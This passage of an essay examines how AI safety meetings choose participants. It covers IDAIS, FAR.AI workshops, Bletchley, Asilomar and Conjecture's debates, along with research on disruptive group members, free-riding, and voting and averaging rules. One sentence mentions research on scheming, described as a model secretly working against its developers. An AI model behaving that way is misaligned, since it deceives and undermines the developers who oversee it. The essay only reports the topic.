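The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller and put more weight on seniority. Computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which started inside FAR.AI and became independent in 2024, now runs the series, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026. In three days the participants wrote and signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua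 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

IDAIS publishes its statements with the name and position of everyone who signed. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show that six people signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025, including the heads of FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. IDAIS evidently also invites people who are not computer scientists but whom governments listen to. Mary Robinson, a lawyer and former president of Ireland, signed the 2024 statement, as did Tino Cuéllar, who then ran a think tank.

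The British government chose the guests for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The government published the names of the participating organisations, a declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU, and summaries of the round-table discussions. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent the prime minister an open letter criticising it. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which later ran the People's Panel, coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also said it concentrated on speculative risks from systems built by the same companies that were helping to shape the rules.

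The Bletchley summit was a policy meeting as well as a technical one, because governments and companies used it to agree on testing models before release. The people left out therefore had a stronger complaint than someone FAR.AI turns away from a talk on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The UK government could reply that its guest list included civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and that a discussion among 150 people is already hard.

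Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, but the team that runs it gives posting rights mainly to people with a record of alignment research. The same team runs the discussion site LessWrong, where everything posted to the Forum also appears and any registered user can comment. Moderators can promote a good LessWrong post by an outsider to the Forum, so an unknown person can earn attention by writing. This works less well for a nurse who has one important fact to contribute but doesn't want to write essays.

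### The precedent of Asilomar

People who defend expert meetings on dangerous technology often cite the February 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California. Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread disease. Berg and the other organisers then invited about 140 people to Asilomar. Most were molecular biologists, but there were also a few lawyers and a group of journalists who agreed to hold their stories until the conference was over. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, held an invitation-only conference on AI at the same centre.

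After three and a half days, most participants agreed that the research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries adopted the recommendations, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of meetings between American and Chinese AI experts.

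The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda, and did not address wider ethical questions. This made agreement easier, because biologists who disagreed about whether anyone should alter human genes could still agree on which experiments needed a sealed room.

Berg's defence, in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, was that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that the research had gone ahead for decades without documented harm to public health. This good record doesn't prove that the precautions worked. The experiments may have been less dangerous than the participants feared, and the Institutes relaxed their rules within a few years.

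Critics of Asilomar are more concerned with its agenda than with the laboratories. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the scientists there defined the risk narrowly, as an accidental escape from a laboratory, and so decided for everybody else which questions counted. Their definition left out the deliberate release of altered organisms, who would own them and whether some uses were wrong. Hurlbut has also objected to scientists remembering the conference as proof that they foresee the problems of a new technology while the law lags behind. He thinks this story encourages the public to wait for scientists to frame the issue.

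European protests against genetically modified crops in the 1990s give the critics some support, because they were largely about ownership, labelling and environmental effects. But inviting a wider range of people in 1975 may not have prevented them. Nobody was selling such crops yet, and if the participants had tried to address every objection to genetic engineering, they might not have agreed on any laboratory rules.

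The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better comparison. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to examine them, none of whom did this kind of research. After holding hearings, the board decided that the work could continue with somewhat stricter safeguards than the national rules required. The residents understood the technical questions well enough to reach a sensible answer, but they needed months to do it and worked from rules that specialists had already written. Closed expert work followed by open review may suit AI safety too, provided the reviewers have the power to say no.

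### What a guest list protects

The usual argument for selecting participants is that it helps people speak candidly. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Their evidence that this helps people speak freely is the opinion of the organisers of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons.

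The US central bank provides a stronger test. Until 1993, most members of the committee that sets interest rates did not know that staff kept transcripts of their meetings. The bank then began publishing the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members voiced less disagreement once they knew the public would eventually read their words. Studying the same change later, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, particularly among newer members. But the newer members also prepared better and brought more data, and the study suggests that this benefit outweighed the loss. Publicity may therefore make experts more careful as well as more timid. This evidence comes from a different field, however, and the committee's members kept their seats either way, whereas an AI safety researcher who embarrasses an employer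 may lose a job.

A guest list also ensures that participants share enough background to start quickly. It plausibly saves time, though no study seems to have measured how much it saves at AI safety meetings. The London newcomer, a physicist by training, thought the strict selection also made people more willing to trust a stranger. But newcomers can be useful because they ask basic questions. The physicist asked many researchers why they mostly study a model's activations (the signals that a particular input produces) rather than its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training). Their answers varied, which suggests that the specialists had not settled the matter.

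Information hazards justify closing only some meetings. Guest and colleagues worry that participants could pass on ways to make AI more powerful, which might help reckless developers or speed up the whole field. They suggest setting rules against sharing technical details and choosing guests who are likely to follow them. This makes sense for a private discussion of unpublished methods. But FAR.AI posts its talks online, including one on how to evaluate AI for biological risks, so hazards can't be the main reason for restricting who hears them in person. At the release workshop, the organiser could close only the hour in which specialists read the model's answers.

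Space limits how many people can attend, but the limit can vary. FAR.AI's first workshop had 80 guests, and its San Diego workshop had almost four times as many. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* describes several levels of access: 129 people attended the workshop itself, around 250 came to an open social event afterwards and nearly 100 came to an informal meeting on the Monday. The open events let people who had not been chosen take part in some of the conversations that recordings leave out.

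The remaining argument for selection is that it builds trust between rivals. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), Bengio called the 2024 dialogue in Beijing "an extraordinary opportunity to bring together experts from China and the West". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on several arms control treaties and presents IDAIS as its successor, but it isn't an independent source, because the Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the Venice dialogue. Historians cited by Guest and colleagues are more cautious. They found that the scientists never really gave up their national loyalties, but that the ideal of doing so probably preserved some goodwill in bad periods.

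IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when its scientists presented their proposed limits on AI in Beijing. This is the organisers' own account, and the officials' enthusiasm doesn't commit their government to anything. But scientists from rival countries have signed joint statements five times, which would probably have been harder in front of an audience.

Much of the advice on whom to invite also rests on experience from other fields. Guest and colleagues want participants who follow the rules, look beyond official positions, have useful connections and get on well with others. They took this list from handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, mostly about violent conflicts, and only suspect that much of it applies to AI. One of the three, Fynn Heide, went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum and has since been responsible for the kind of practice the advice describes. Choosing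 people who "engage constructively" may keep a meeting civil, but it also makes it easy for organisers to exclude someone who thinks the companies in the room should not be building these systems.

### When Conjecture asked experts to debate in public

At the end of 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried to get leading researchers to debate in public how hard alignment is. According to *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, two sides wrote to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel, when possible with a moderator who helped them find the source of their disagreement. Conjecture planned to publish an edited transcript, but participants could clarify their statements, remove anything dangerous or embarrassing, or veto publication.

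| Whom Conjecture asked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center | Took part, with publication to follow |
| John Wentworth, an independent researcher | Took part, with publication to follow |
| A researcher at DeepMind | Took part, but the transcript was unfinished |
| A researcher at OpenAI | Took part, but OpenAI strongly advised against publication |
| People at Anthropic | Did not take part because of the company's strict rules on public statements |
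| People at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Were not interested at the time |

The retrospective first gave the impression that many employers had refused permission. In the comments, the DeepMind researcher objected that his employer had not discouraged him and that the delay was because Conjecture still had to tidy the transcript. Conjecture's representative then admitted overgeneralising. The organisations in the last row had turned down the invitation for lack of interest, and the FTX Future Fund had just lost its money in the collapse of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. Only two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly stood in the way.

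This is some evidence for the candour argument, since OpenAI's researcher was willing to write for two hours in private and the company objected only to publication. But Anthropic's staff cited the risk of bad publicity, and a company's wish to avoid embarrassment is a poor reason to keep the public out of a debate about safety. Conjecture also suggested that a better-known host might have had more success. It paused the project because the discussions took a lot of time and so few could be published, even though participants and moderators had found them valuable.

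### What selection costs

One danger is that guests who resemble each other will make each other more certain. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with one another, and had residents of conservative Colorado Springs do the same. Afterward, the Boulder groups had moved further left, the Colorado Springs groups had moved further right, and members of each group disagreed less among themselves. The participants were not experts, and specialists who argue about data may behave differently. Hong and Page's theorem, which is sometimes cited here as well, gives no reliable guidance on whom to invite.

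The published programmes appear to include a range of opinions. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave only seven of the 32 talks listed for San Diego. In Singapore, Mark Brakel spoke about the tactics that big AI companies use to resist regulation. In London, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield argued that research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, may rest on circular methods. But the speakers' disagreements are mostly about how to make advanced AI safe. It is hard to tell from the programmes how often organisers invite someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or a union official who cares more about jobs.

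A small field also depends on a few funders and employers. The San Diego workshop included a panel of the leading funders of alignment research, and FAR.AI advertises the series to donors looking for projects to support. A young researcher who criticises a developer there may be doing so in front of a future boss or grant reviewer. Some might keep quiet for that reason, but there is no good measure of how many do. Berg saw a similar danger in biology. He thought Asilomar had worked partly because most of its scientists came from public institutions, and he warned that it would be too late for such a meeting once company scientists dominated a field, as they already do in AI safety.

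Funding can damage a meeting's reputation even if it changes nobody's mind. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. Guest and colleagues add that different critics found the conferences too communist and too anti-communist, and that President Johnson's administration avoided them for fear of political attacks. Such suspicion can do harm even when it is unfair, because a safety finding has little effect if the people who have to act on it think the industry bought it.

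Berg thought that inviting journalists had protected Asilomar from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". Guest and colleagues record his opinion but suspect that confidentiality usually matters more for talks between Americans and Chinese. They are probably right about those talks, but the case for confidentiality is much weaker for a workshop where most guests come from friendly countries and the organisers put the talks on YouTube.

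### Between open and closed

An organiser could reserve some places for senior people from other disciplines. Ten places at a workshop for 200 would take up 5% of its capacity. Most of the ten may contribute little, but two or three might notice an assumption that everyone else has stopped questioning. At Asilomar, for example, lawyers warned that scientists might be sued over infections, and by several accounts this did much to persuade those who had resisted any rules. The visitors would need to learn quickly and be willing to ask questions that sound naive, and pairing each of them with a specialist would help. Like the virologist, however, they would not represent the public.

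The Chatham House Rule lets participants share what was said at a meeting but not who said it. When Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, co-hosted a closed workshop for over 20 people in Singapore in December 2024, it published a summary without attributing anything to individuals and warned that participants might not endorse all of it. Readers can't tell whether a reassuring remark came from an academic or from someone whose company sells the model. The organiser could reduce this problem by reporting opinions by type of employer, for example that eight of ten company researchers thought a safeguard was adequate but only three of ten academics did. It would be hard to identify individual speakers in groups of that size.

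Organisers can also publish what participants read beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) began as the briefing for a dialogue held under the Chatham House Rule in July 2026. Outsiders can check it for slant or missing topics without learning who said what. The United Nations, by contrast, publishes transcripts of its Global Dialogue. The founding resolution, quoted in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, calls for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". Publishing transcripts suits a policy body, although governments seldom admit doubts on the record.

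Some AI safety meetings name everyone who took part. The participants' page for Singapore's 2025 conference on AI, SCAI (2025), has 111 entries with names and positions, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists its contributors. Such a list lets critics count the company employees, but it may deter people whose government or employer would object. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only those who benefit from being named and saying that the list is partial.

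It would be easier for organisers to explain how they choose participants. On its page for the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, planned for September 2026, FAR.AI describes the event as being for academics and safety researchers, from professors to advanced early-career scholars, and invites others who are interested to apply. FAR.AI could add its selection criteria, the number of applicants it turned down and a breakdown of guests by employer and discipline. Outsiders could then check whether an apparently neutral standard, such as a list of publications, mostly admits people from the same few institutions, and no confidential remarks would be revealed.

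People can also contribute without attending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey chaired by Bengio, names the civil society organisations that reviewed it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies. Written review takes up no seats at a meeting and lets an organisation consult its own experts before it answers. But reviewers see a draft after others have chosen its questions, and Jasanoff and Hurlbut raise the same objection to Asilomar. To meet it, an organiser would have to send out the agenda for comment before sending the invitations.

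## How much harm can one disruptive participant do to a group?

The organiser of the release workshop feared that one person might talk over everybody for two days. Research on teams partly supports this worry, though none of it seems to come from AI safety meetings. The most quoted figure is that one such person cuts a group's performance by 30 to 40%. It comes from an experiment with students that apparently never appeared in a journal.

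### The "bad apple" model

According to Churchman, in *When You Work with a Jerk*, Eliza Byington noticed that her office became much friendlier while one mocking colleague was off sick, and unfriendly again when he returned. She and her husband, Will Felps, then a doctoral student in management, looked for research that might explain this. Felps, Mitchell and Byington (2006), in *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, reviewed the studies and proposed a model of how one member can make a small team fail. Their "bad apple" is someone who persistently does at least one of three things:

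- withholds effort, leaving the work to others;
- expresses negative feelings, such as gloom, anxiety or irritation;
- breaks interpersonal norms, for example by mocking, cursing at or publicly embarrassing people.

They leave out people who lack ability and people who disagree about how to reach the group's goals. Their term is still broader than "disruptive participant" because it includes someone who withholds effort by looking at his phone throughout the workshop, even though he doesn't stop anyone else from working.

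In the model, the damage builds up in stages:

1. Teammates notice the behaviour and try to change it, or try to get rid of the person. If either works, the harm is modest.
2. If both fail, teammates react. They resent someone who withholds effort, catch the mood of someone who is always negative, and stop trusting someone who insults them.
3. They then protect themselves by losing their temper, taking revenge, pretending nothing is wrong or withdrawing.
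4. These reactions spread. People copy the bad behaviour, take their anger out on bystanders and decide that the group isn't worth belonging to.
5. Motivation, cooperation and learning suffer, the group performs badly, and its best members may leave.

The harm therefore depends largely on whether teammates have any power over the person. Felps and colleagues expect the worst results when the bad apple is senior, well connected or has skills that nobody else has. At the workshop, a chair could easily interrupt an unknown visitor who wouldn't stop talking, but might hesitate to interrupt the head of a laboratory that had paid for the event. A guest list that favours senior people doesn't reduce this danger and may increase it.

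The model also concerns small groups whose members depend on one another and expect to keep working together. It applies better to a dozen scientists drafting a joint statement than to 200 people listening to talks.

### Evidence from workplaces

Felps and colleagues relied mainly on evidence that a team's lowest score on a personality trait often predicts how well the team does. In 1998 Murray Barrick and colleagues studied 51 manufacturing teams and found that team performance had a correlation of 0.34 with the score of the least conscientious member and 0.32 with that of the least agreeable. Squaring these figures shows that each score accounts for 10 to 12% of the variation in performance, which is a lot for one person's questionnaire but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The causes are also uncertain, because a badly managed factory might both attract disagreeable workers and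 perform poorly.

Felps and colleagues acknowledge that these studies are inadequate, since people can behave better or worse than their personality scores suggest. Suzanne Bell's 2007 meta-analysis, which combined many studies, gives another reason for caution. A team's lowest agreeableness score strongly predicted performance in workplaces, but personality made a negligible difference in laboratory studies. Perhaps laboratory groups, which typically meet once and briefly, don't last long enough for irritation to build up. People at a two-day workshop spend more time together than a typical laboratory group but less than a workplace team.

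People's memories are weaker evidence. In a follow-up survey mentioned in a University of Washington press release, the vast majority of respondents could name at least one bad apple who had damaged an organisation. But people often look for someone to blame after something goes wrong. In an experiment by Mitchell and Wood, nurse managers read about a nurse who had left a bed rail down, and recommended much harsher punishment if the patient had fallen out and broken a hip, although the nurse's mistake was the same. Members of a failed team may likewise remember a colleague's ordinary grumbling as sabotage.

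### Where the 30 to 40% figure comes from

In Felps's own experiment, teams of four undergraduates had 45 minutes to make basic management decisions, and each member of the best teams would receive $100. In some teams, the fourth member was Nick, who was secretly working for the researchers and played one of three parts. As the jerk, he dismissed everyone's ideas and offered none of his own. As the slacker, he put his feet on the table, sent text messages and ate a sandwich. As the pessimist, he laid his head on the table and doubted that the team could succeed.

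Churchman, who interviewed Felps, reports that teams with Nick scored 30 to 40% lower than teams without him. His teammates argued with one another, shared less information and started to behave like him. Coyle (2017), in *The Remedy for Bad Apples*, reports that there were 40 groups and that the drop was about the same whichever of the three parts Nick played. One group performed well whatever Nick did, apparently because one member, a diplomat's son, kept the others engaged.

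This experiment is not in the 2006 paper that many pages cite for it, and it probably took place after the paper came out. The paper reviews other people's studies, and near the end Felps and colleagues suggest planting someone in a laboratory group to test their ideas. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, lists such a study as still "planned". The abstract does not include a student's name, but its wording is very close to the paper's, and the UNSW page *Associate Professor Will Felps* lists a 2007 grant from the US National Science Foundation.

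Felps may have reported the data in his doctoral thesis. He completed his doctorate in 2007, and Churchman says his thesis was on this subject. However, UNSW's list of his publications, which runs to 2023, includes no article about the experiment. The popular accounts don't give the average scores, how much the groups varied or any statistical test. They also disagree on details. Coyle calls Nick an actor, Churchman calls him a student, and Isegoria's *Three negative archetypes* (2018) calls him a graduate student and describes the task as writing a marketing plan for a start-up.

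The figure became well known anyway. The American radio programme This American Life broadcast an interview with Felps in December 2008. Coding Horror's *The Bad Apple* summarised the interview for programmers and linked to the 2006 paper as the text of the study. Robert Sutton, a management professor at Stanford, wrote about the research in the Wall Street Journal, and both ABA Journal's *Slackers and Jerks at Work Can Decrease Team Performance* and Knowledge at Wharton's *the bad apple syndrome* took the figure from his article. An online fact-check, *R0007/2026-03-20/C006* (2026), rates it 95–99% likely that the 2006 paper demonstrated the effect experimentally, but lists access to the full text among the missing evidence. These pages all seem to repeat what Felps said about one experiment rather than confirm it independently.

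Even if every detail is right, the number is hard to interpret. If Felps divided 40 groups evenly between Nick's three roles and a comparison without him, each had only ten groups, too few to show that the three roles did equal damage. Nick also knew what the researchers hoped to find, and may have acted more convincingly in some groups than in others. The percentage depends on the scoring scale too. A fall from 50 points to 35 is 30%, but if every team got 20 extra points for handing something in, the same 15-point fall would be from 70 to 55, or 21%.

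The experiment is still some evidence that an idle or hostile person can harm a small group of students with no appointed leader. It isn't good enough evidence for an organiser to calculate how much harm would come from letting anyone attend a meeting.

The closest thing to a replication is a doctoral experiment, *The bad apple spoils the bunch* (Bradley, 2008). Bradley planted a trained participant who behaved either agreeably or disagreeably, and varied how much team members depended on one another for information, goals and rewards. The results supported the general idea that a disagreeable teammate upsets people and that this affects how they work together. In the more interdependent teams, members' saliva contained more cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. But these teams worked together better, although Bradley had expected them to do worse. Stress may sometimes make people try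 harder to cooperate, so an unpleasant meeting isn't necessarily unproductive.

### Experiments with a shared fund

Economists have studied withheld effort more precisely, using experiments called public goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed.

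Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put into a shared fund by 1.6 and splits it equally. If they all put in everything, each ends up with $16. If one player keeps her $10, the other three put in $30, which becomes $48, and each player gets $12. She now has $22 and the others have $12 each, so they have a reason to stop contributing.

Many people do respond in this way. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that about half of 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, while about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. If three conditional cooperators each match the group's average from the previous round, one person who never gives will reduce the total by a quarter every round:

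| Round | Each cooperator gives | Total in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| 2 | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| 3 | $5.63 | $16.88 |
| 4 | $4.22 | $12.66 |
| 5 | $3.16 | $9.49 |

The free-rider withholds $10 per round. By the fifth round, the other players' reactions have cost the fund another $20.51, which illustrates how one person could do more damage than the loss of their own share of the work.

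Real players are less mechanical than this, but experiments have found effects in the same direction. Angela de Oliveira, Rachel Croson and Catherine Eckel, in *One Bad Apple?* (2015), classified people as selfish or cooperative and put them into groups with different mixtures of the two. Groups that included selfish players contributed less. Felps and colleagues also describe a 2003 experiment by Chen and Bachrach in which one persistent free-rider sharply reduced the other members' contributions.

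However, these experiments suggest that free-riders are common. If 30% of people give nothing, a random group of four has a 76% chance of including at least one of them. Groups can also defend themselves. When Fehr and Gächter let players pay to fine one another, contributions rose instead of dwindling. This fits the claim by Felps and colleagues that the harm is greatest when teammates have no power over the offender.

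Safety researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to share unpublished results or carefully read a colleague's draft, and some may stop if others never return the favour. But players in these games can't interrupt, insult or bore each other, so the games are evidence about idle participants more than about disruptive ones.

### Do some members dominate a discussion?

Evidence about public forums is more reassuring. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and colleagues compared opinions before and after small-group discussions in 21 Deliberative Polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. They counted it as domination if a group's average opinion moved towards the initial views of its socially advantaged members. They found no regular or strong tendency of this kind, and the slight pattern was in the opposite direction.

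People don't all take an equal part in discussions. Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues found in the 1950s that men and people with higher-status jobs talked more in mock juries. The result from the Deliberative Polls shows only that advantaged members don't usually pull a group's opinions towards their own. A participant who repeats the same complaint for half the session may persuade nobody and still stop the group from discussing anything else, a harm that Luskin and colleagues' measure wouldn't detect.

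Deliberative Polls also have trained moderators, whose job includes preventing anyone from taking over. Organisers invite participants at random, so a group is unlikely to include someone with a grievance against the speakers. An open workshop on AI might well attract such people, because anyone who feels strongly enough can register. The polls show that ordinary people can discuss a subject without one side taking over if the moderation is good, but they provide little evidence about a meeting with open registration and a weak chair.

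### What kind of task is a workshop?

In his 1972 book on group productivity, the psychologist Ivan Steiner distinguished tasks by how members' contributions combine. On an additive task, the group's result is the sum of its members' contributions. On a disjunctive task, it is the maximum, so the group does as well as its best member. On a conjunctive task, it is the minimum, so the group does only as well as its weakest member.

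| Task | Example at the release workshop | If one of four equally able members contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Scoring hundreds of the model's answers | The result falls by 25% |
| Disjunctive | Finding a flaw in a safeguard | The result doesn't fall, provided someone else finds the flaw |
| Conjunctive | Keeping dangerous test results secret | The task fails if that person leaks them |

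Steiner used the term "potential productivity" for what a group could achieve. He argued that groups usually fall short of it because of process losses, which come from poor coordination or lower motivation. A disruptive participant does harm mainly by causing these losses. The virologist may know exactly what is wrong with the safeguard, but that won't help if somebody talks over her whenever she tries to explain it.

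The interpretation of Felps's figure also depends on this distinction. If his exercise was additive, replacing one of four students with someone who did nothing useful would cut the score by 25% even if nobody else changed their behaviour. A total fall of 30 to 40% would then mean that the other three did about 7 to 20% worse than usual, which would still be a real effect but much smaller than losing a third of their work. If the exercise was disjunctive, Nick's missing contribution would have mattered little, and nearly all the loss would have come from his effect on the others. The popular accounts don't describe the scoring well enough to tell which it was.

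Coding Horror concludes that a team's worst member is the best predictor of its performance. This is plausible for conjunctive tasks but doesn't follow for other kinds. Felps and colleagues cite a laboratory study by LePine and colleagues in which the least conscientious member's score predicted team performance and the average score did not. LePine's group took this as evidence that the task was conjunctive. So the finding shouldn't be generalized to every kind of team, especially one looking for a single good idea.

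Most research discussions at an alignment workshop are probably closer to disjunctive tasks. If one person out of 200 notices that an experiment was badly designed, the others can benefit even if dozens of them contributed nothing. This favours inviting more people, including some who may turn out to be useless. If each outsider has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw that the specialists missed, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty outsiders judging independently will notice it.

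Secrets are easier to keep in small meetings. If each guest has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 guests and 87% with 200. An organiser who wants both new ideas and secrecy therefore has another reason to close only the session on hazardous results. One person can also block a joint statement if every participant has to sign it, but a majority vote would remove that problem.

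Disruption also takes up time when everyone is listening, a limited resource in workshops that Steiner's categories don't capture well. A person who wastes ten minutes of a plenary session for 200 people uses up more than 33 hours of their combined time, compared with 50 minutes in a discussion group of five. A small group feels the disruption more strongly, as Felps and colleagues argue, but a large audience can lose more time in total. This harm doesn't require contagion or defensive reactions, and even a friendly person can cause it by asking a very long question.

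No published study seems to have measured what a disruptive participant does to an AI safety meeting. The worry rests on evidence from students, workplaces and public forums. Workshop guests have professional reputations to protect, unlike the students, and can avoid an unpleasant person more easily than factory workers can. They may also be much more invested in the argument than members of the public. An organiser could learn more by assigning guests to discussion groups at random, asking neutral observers to record interruptions, and comparing what the groups produced. Asking only the guests would be less reliable, because members of groups that achieved little would have a reason to blame somebody.

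## Which decision rules let one participant change the outcome?

Depending on the decision rule, one participant can have almost no influence on the result or can control it, even if nobody else is upset or distracted. An organiser can often change the rule more easily than the list of participants.

### Votes and vetoes

Suppose the release workshop has 50 participants who want to publish a joint recommendation, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing to sign for any reason. If the recommendation needs unanimous support, the chance that at least one person blocks it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten participants it would be 18%, and with 200 it would be 98%.

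Under majority rule, one participant voting no changes the outcome only if the other votes are tied. If each of 50 other voters is equally likely to vote yes or no, they tie about 11% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of voting yes, they tie about 4% of the time.

A group can also choose a rule between these two:

| Objectors needed to block | Chance of a block among 50 people |
|---|---|
| 1 (unanimity) | 64% |
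| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 25 (simple majority) | Practically zero |

Requiring just three objectors, instead of one, to block a decision removes most of the danger. Rough consensus removes more of it, because the group must answer objections but can proceed without the objector's agreement. The percentages assume that people decide independently. If one developer employs three participants and tells them all to object, the three-objector rule gives that developer a veto.

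A unanimity rule gives every participant a veto, but whether this favors caution depends on what the developer does if the group fails to agree. If the developer will hold the model back without a joint recommendation, one cautious participant can stop the release. If it will release the model anyway, one supporter of the release can stop the other 49 participants from formally advising against it.

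One advantage of requiring unanimity is that the others can't outvote the virologist if she is the only person who sees that the model's instructions would work. But the rule gives the same protection to someone who is wrong.

### Averages and medians

Groups that estimate a risk usually combine numbers instead of counting votes. Suppose nine specialists put the chance of a serious incident at 10% and one puts it at 100%. The mean is (9 × 10 + 100) ÷ 10 = 19%, so one person has almost doubled the group's estimate. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is still 10%.

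This can decide whether a model is released. In the earlier example, the model was released if the estimated chance of an incident was below 2%. If nine specialists say 1% and one says 100%, the model is released if the group uses the median (1%) but not if it uses the mean (10.9%).

Some forecasters prefer to convert each probability into odds and take the geometric mean, which gives more influence to extreme answers. With nine estimates of 10% and one of 99%, the result is about 18%. But if the tenth person says 100%, the odds are infinite and the group's answer becomes 100%, whatever the other nine say. Anyone who uses this method has to forbid answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

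One participant can sometimes move the median more than the mean. If four people say 5%, four say 40% and a ninth has yet to answer, the ninth can set the median anywhere from 5% to 40%, but can only move the mean between 20% and about 31%. An outlier has little effect on the median when most people agree, but the person in the middle has a lot of power over it when the group is split, as it may well be over a release.

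The median also discourages exaggeration. Suppose nine people say 10% and the tenth believes 30%. Under the mean, an honest answer from the tenth person gives a group estimate of 12%, while claiming 100% gives 19%, which is closer to their view. The median is 10% either way. In the split group, an honest 30% makes the median 30%, and claiming 100% would move it past their view, to 40%. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules give people no reason to misreport if each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view.

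However, the median also ignores useful information. The person who said 100% may be the only one who has tested the model's instructions in a laboratory. It makes sense to ask outliers for their reasons before calculating anything, and then let everyone revise their estimates.

### Speaking time

Neither a majority vote nor a median limits how long each person talks. In a 90-minute meeting of 15 people, an equal share is 6 minutes each. If one person speaks for 30 minutes, the other 14 are left with an average of about 4.3 minutes each, which is more than a quarter below an equal share.

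A participant who talks too long can change the outcome without persuading anybody. If the agenda has six items of 15 minutes each, someone who speaks for 24 minutes more than their fair share can leave no time for at least the last item. If that item was whether to recommend a delay, the group will not recommend one.

### A participant who never changes their mind

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of how the members of a committee might reach agreement:

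1. Each person starts with an opinion, expressed as a number.
2. Each person gives a weight to every member, including themselves, and the weights add up to 1.
3. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of everyone's current opinions.

Suppose ten people give one another equal weight. Nine start at 1, which means they fully support a safeguard, and the tenth starts at 0. If everyone follows the model, they all reach 0.9 after one round and stay there.

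Suppose that the tenth person never moves. If *x* is the shared opinion of the other nine, their next opinion is (9*x* + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.9*x*. If they start at 1, their opinion after *t* rounds is 0.9*ᵗ*, which is about 0.35 after ten rounds and tends to 0. The tenth person has no more weight than anyone else, but because that person never moves, the others' support falls by a tenth of its current level in every round.

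This result depends on four assumptions:

- the tenth person never moves at all;
- the others keep giving that person the same weight, however unreasonable they seem;
- nobody holds on to the reasons for their original opinion;
- the discussion continues indefinitely, and no new evidence arrives.

The table shows how changing the second or third assumption affects the nine people's opinion. In the middle column, the nine give the stubborn person a weight of 1%. In the last column, they form each new opinion by giving 20% weight to their original view and 80% to the group's current average, a variation that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later developed.

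| Rounds | Equal weights | 1% weight on the stubborn person | 20% weight on their original view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| In the end | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Giving the stubborn person less weight slows the drift so much that most meetings would end long before it mattered, but it doesn't stop the drift. If participants remember their own reasons, the drift stops well above zero. A second stubborn person also helps, because if one participant always says 0 and another always says 1, the remaining eight settle at 0.5.

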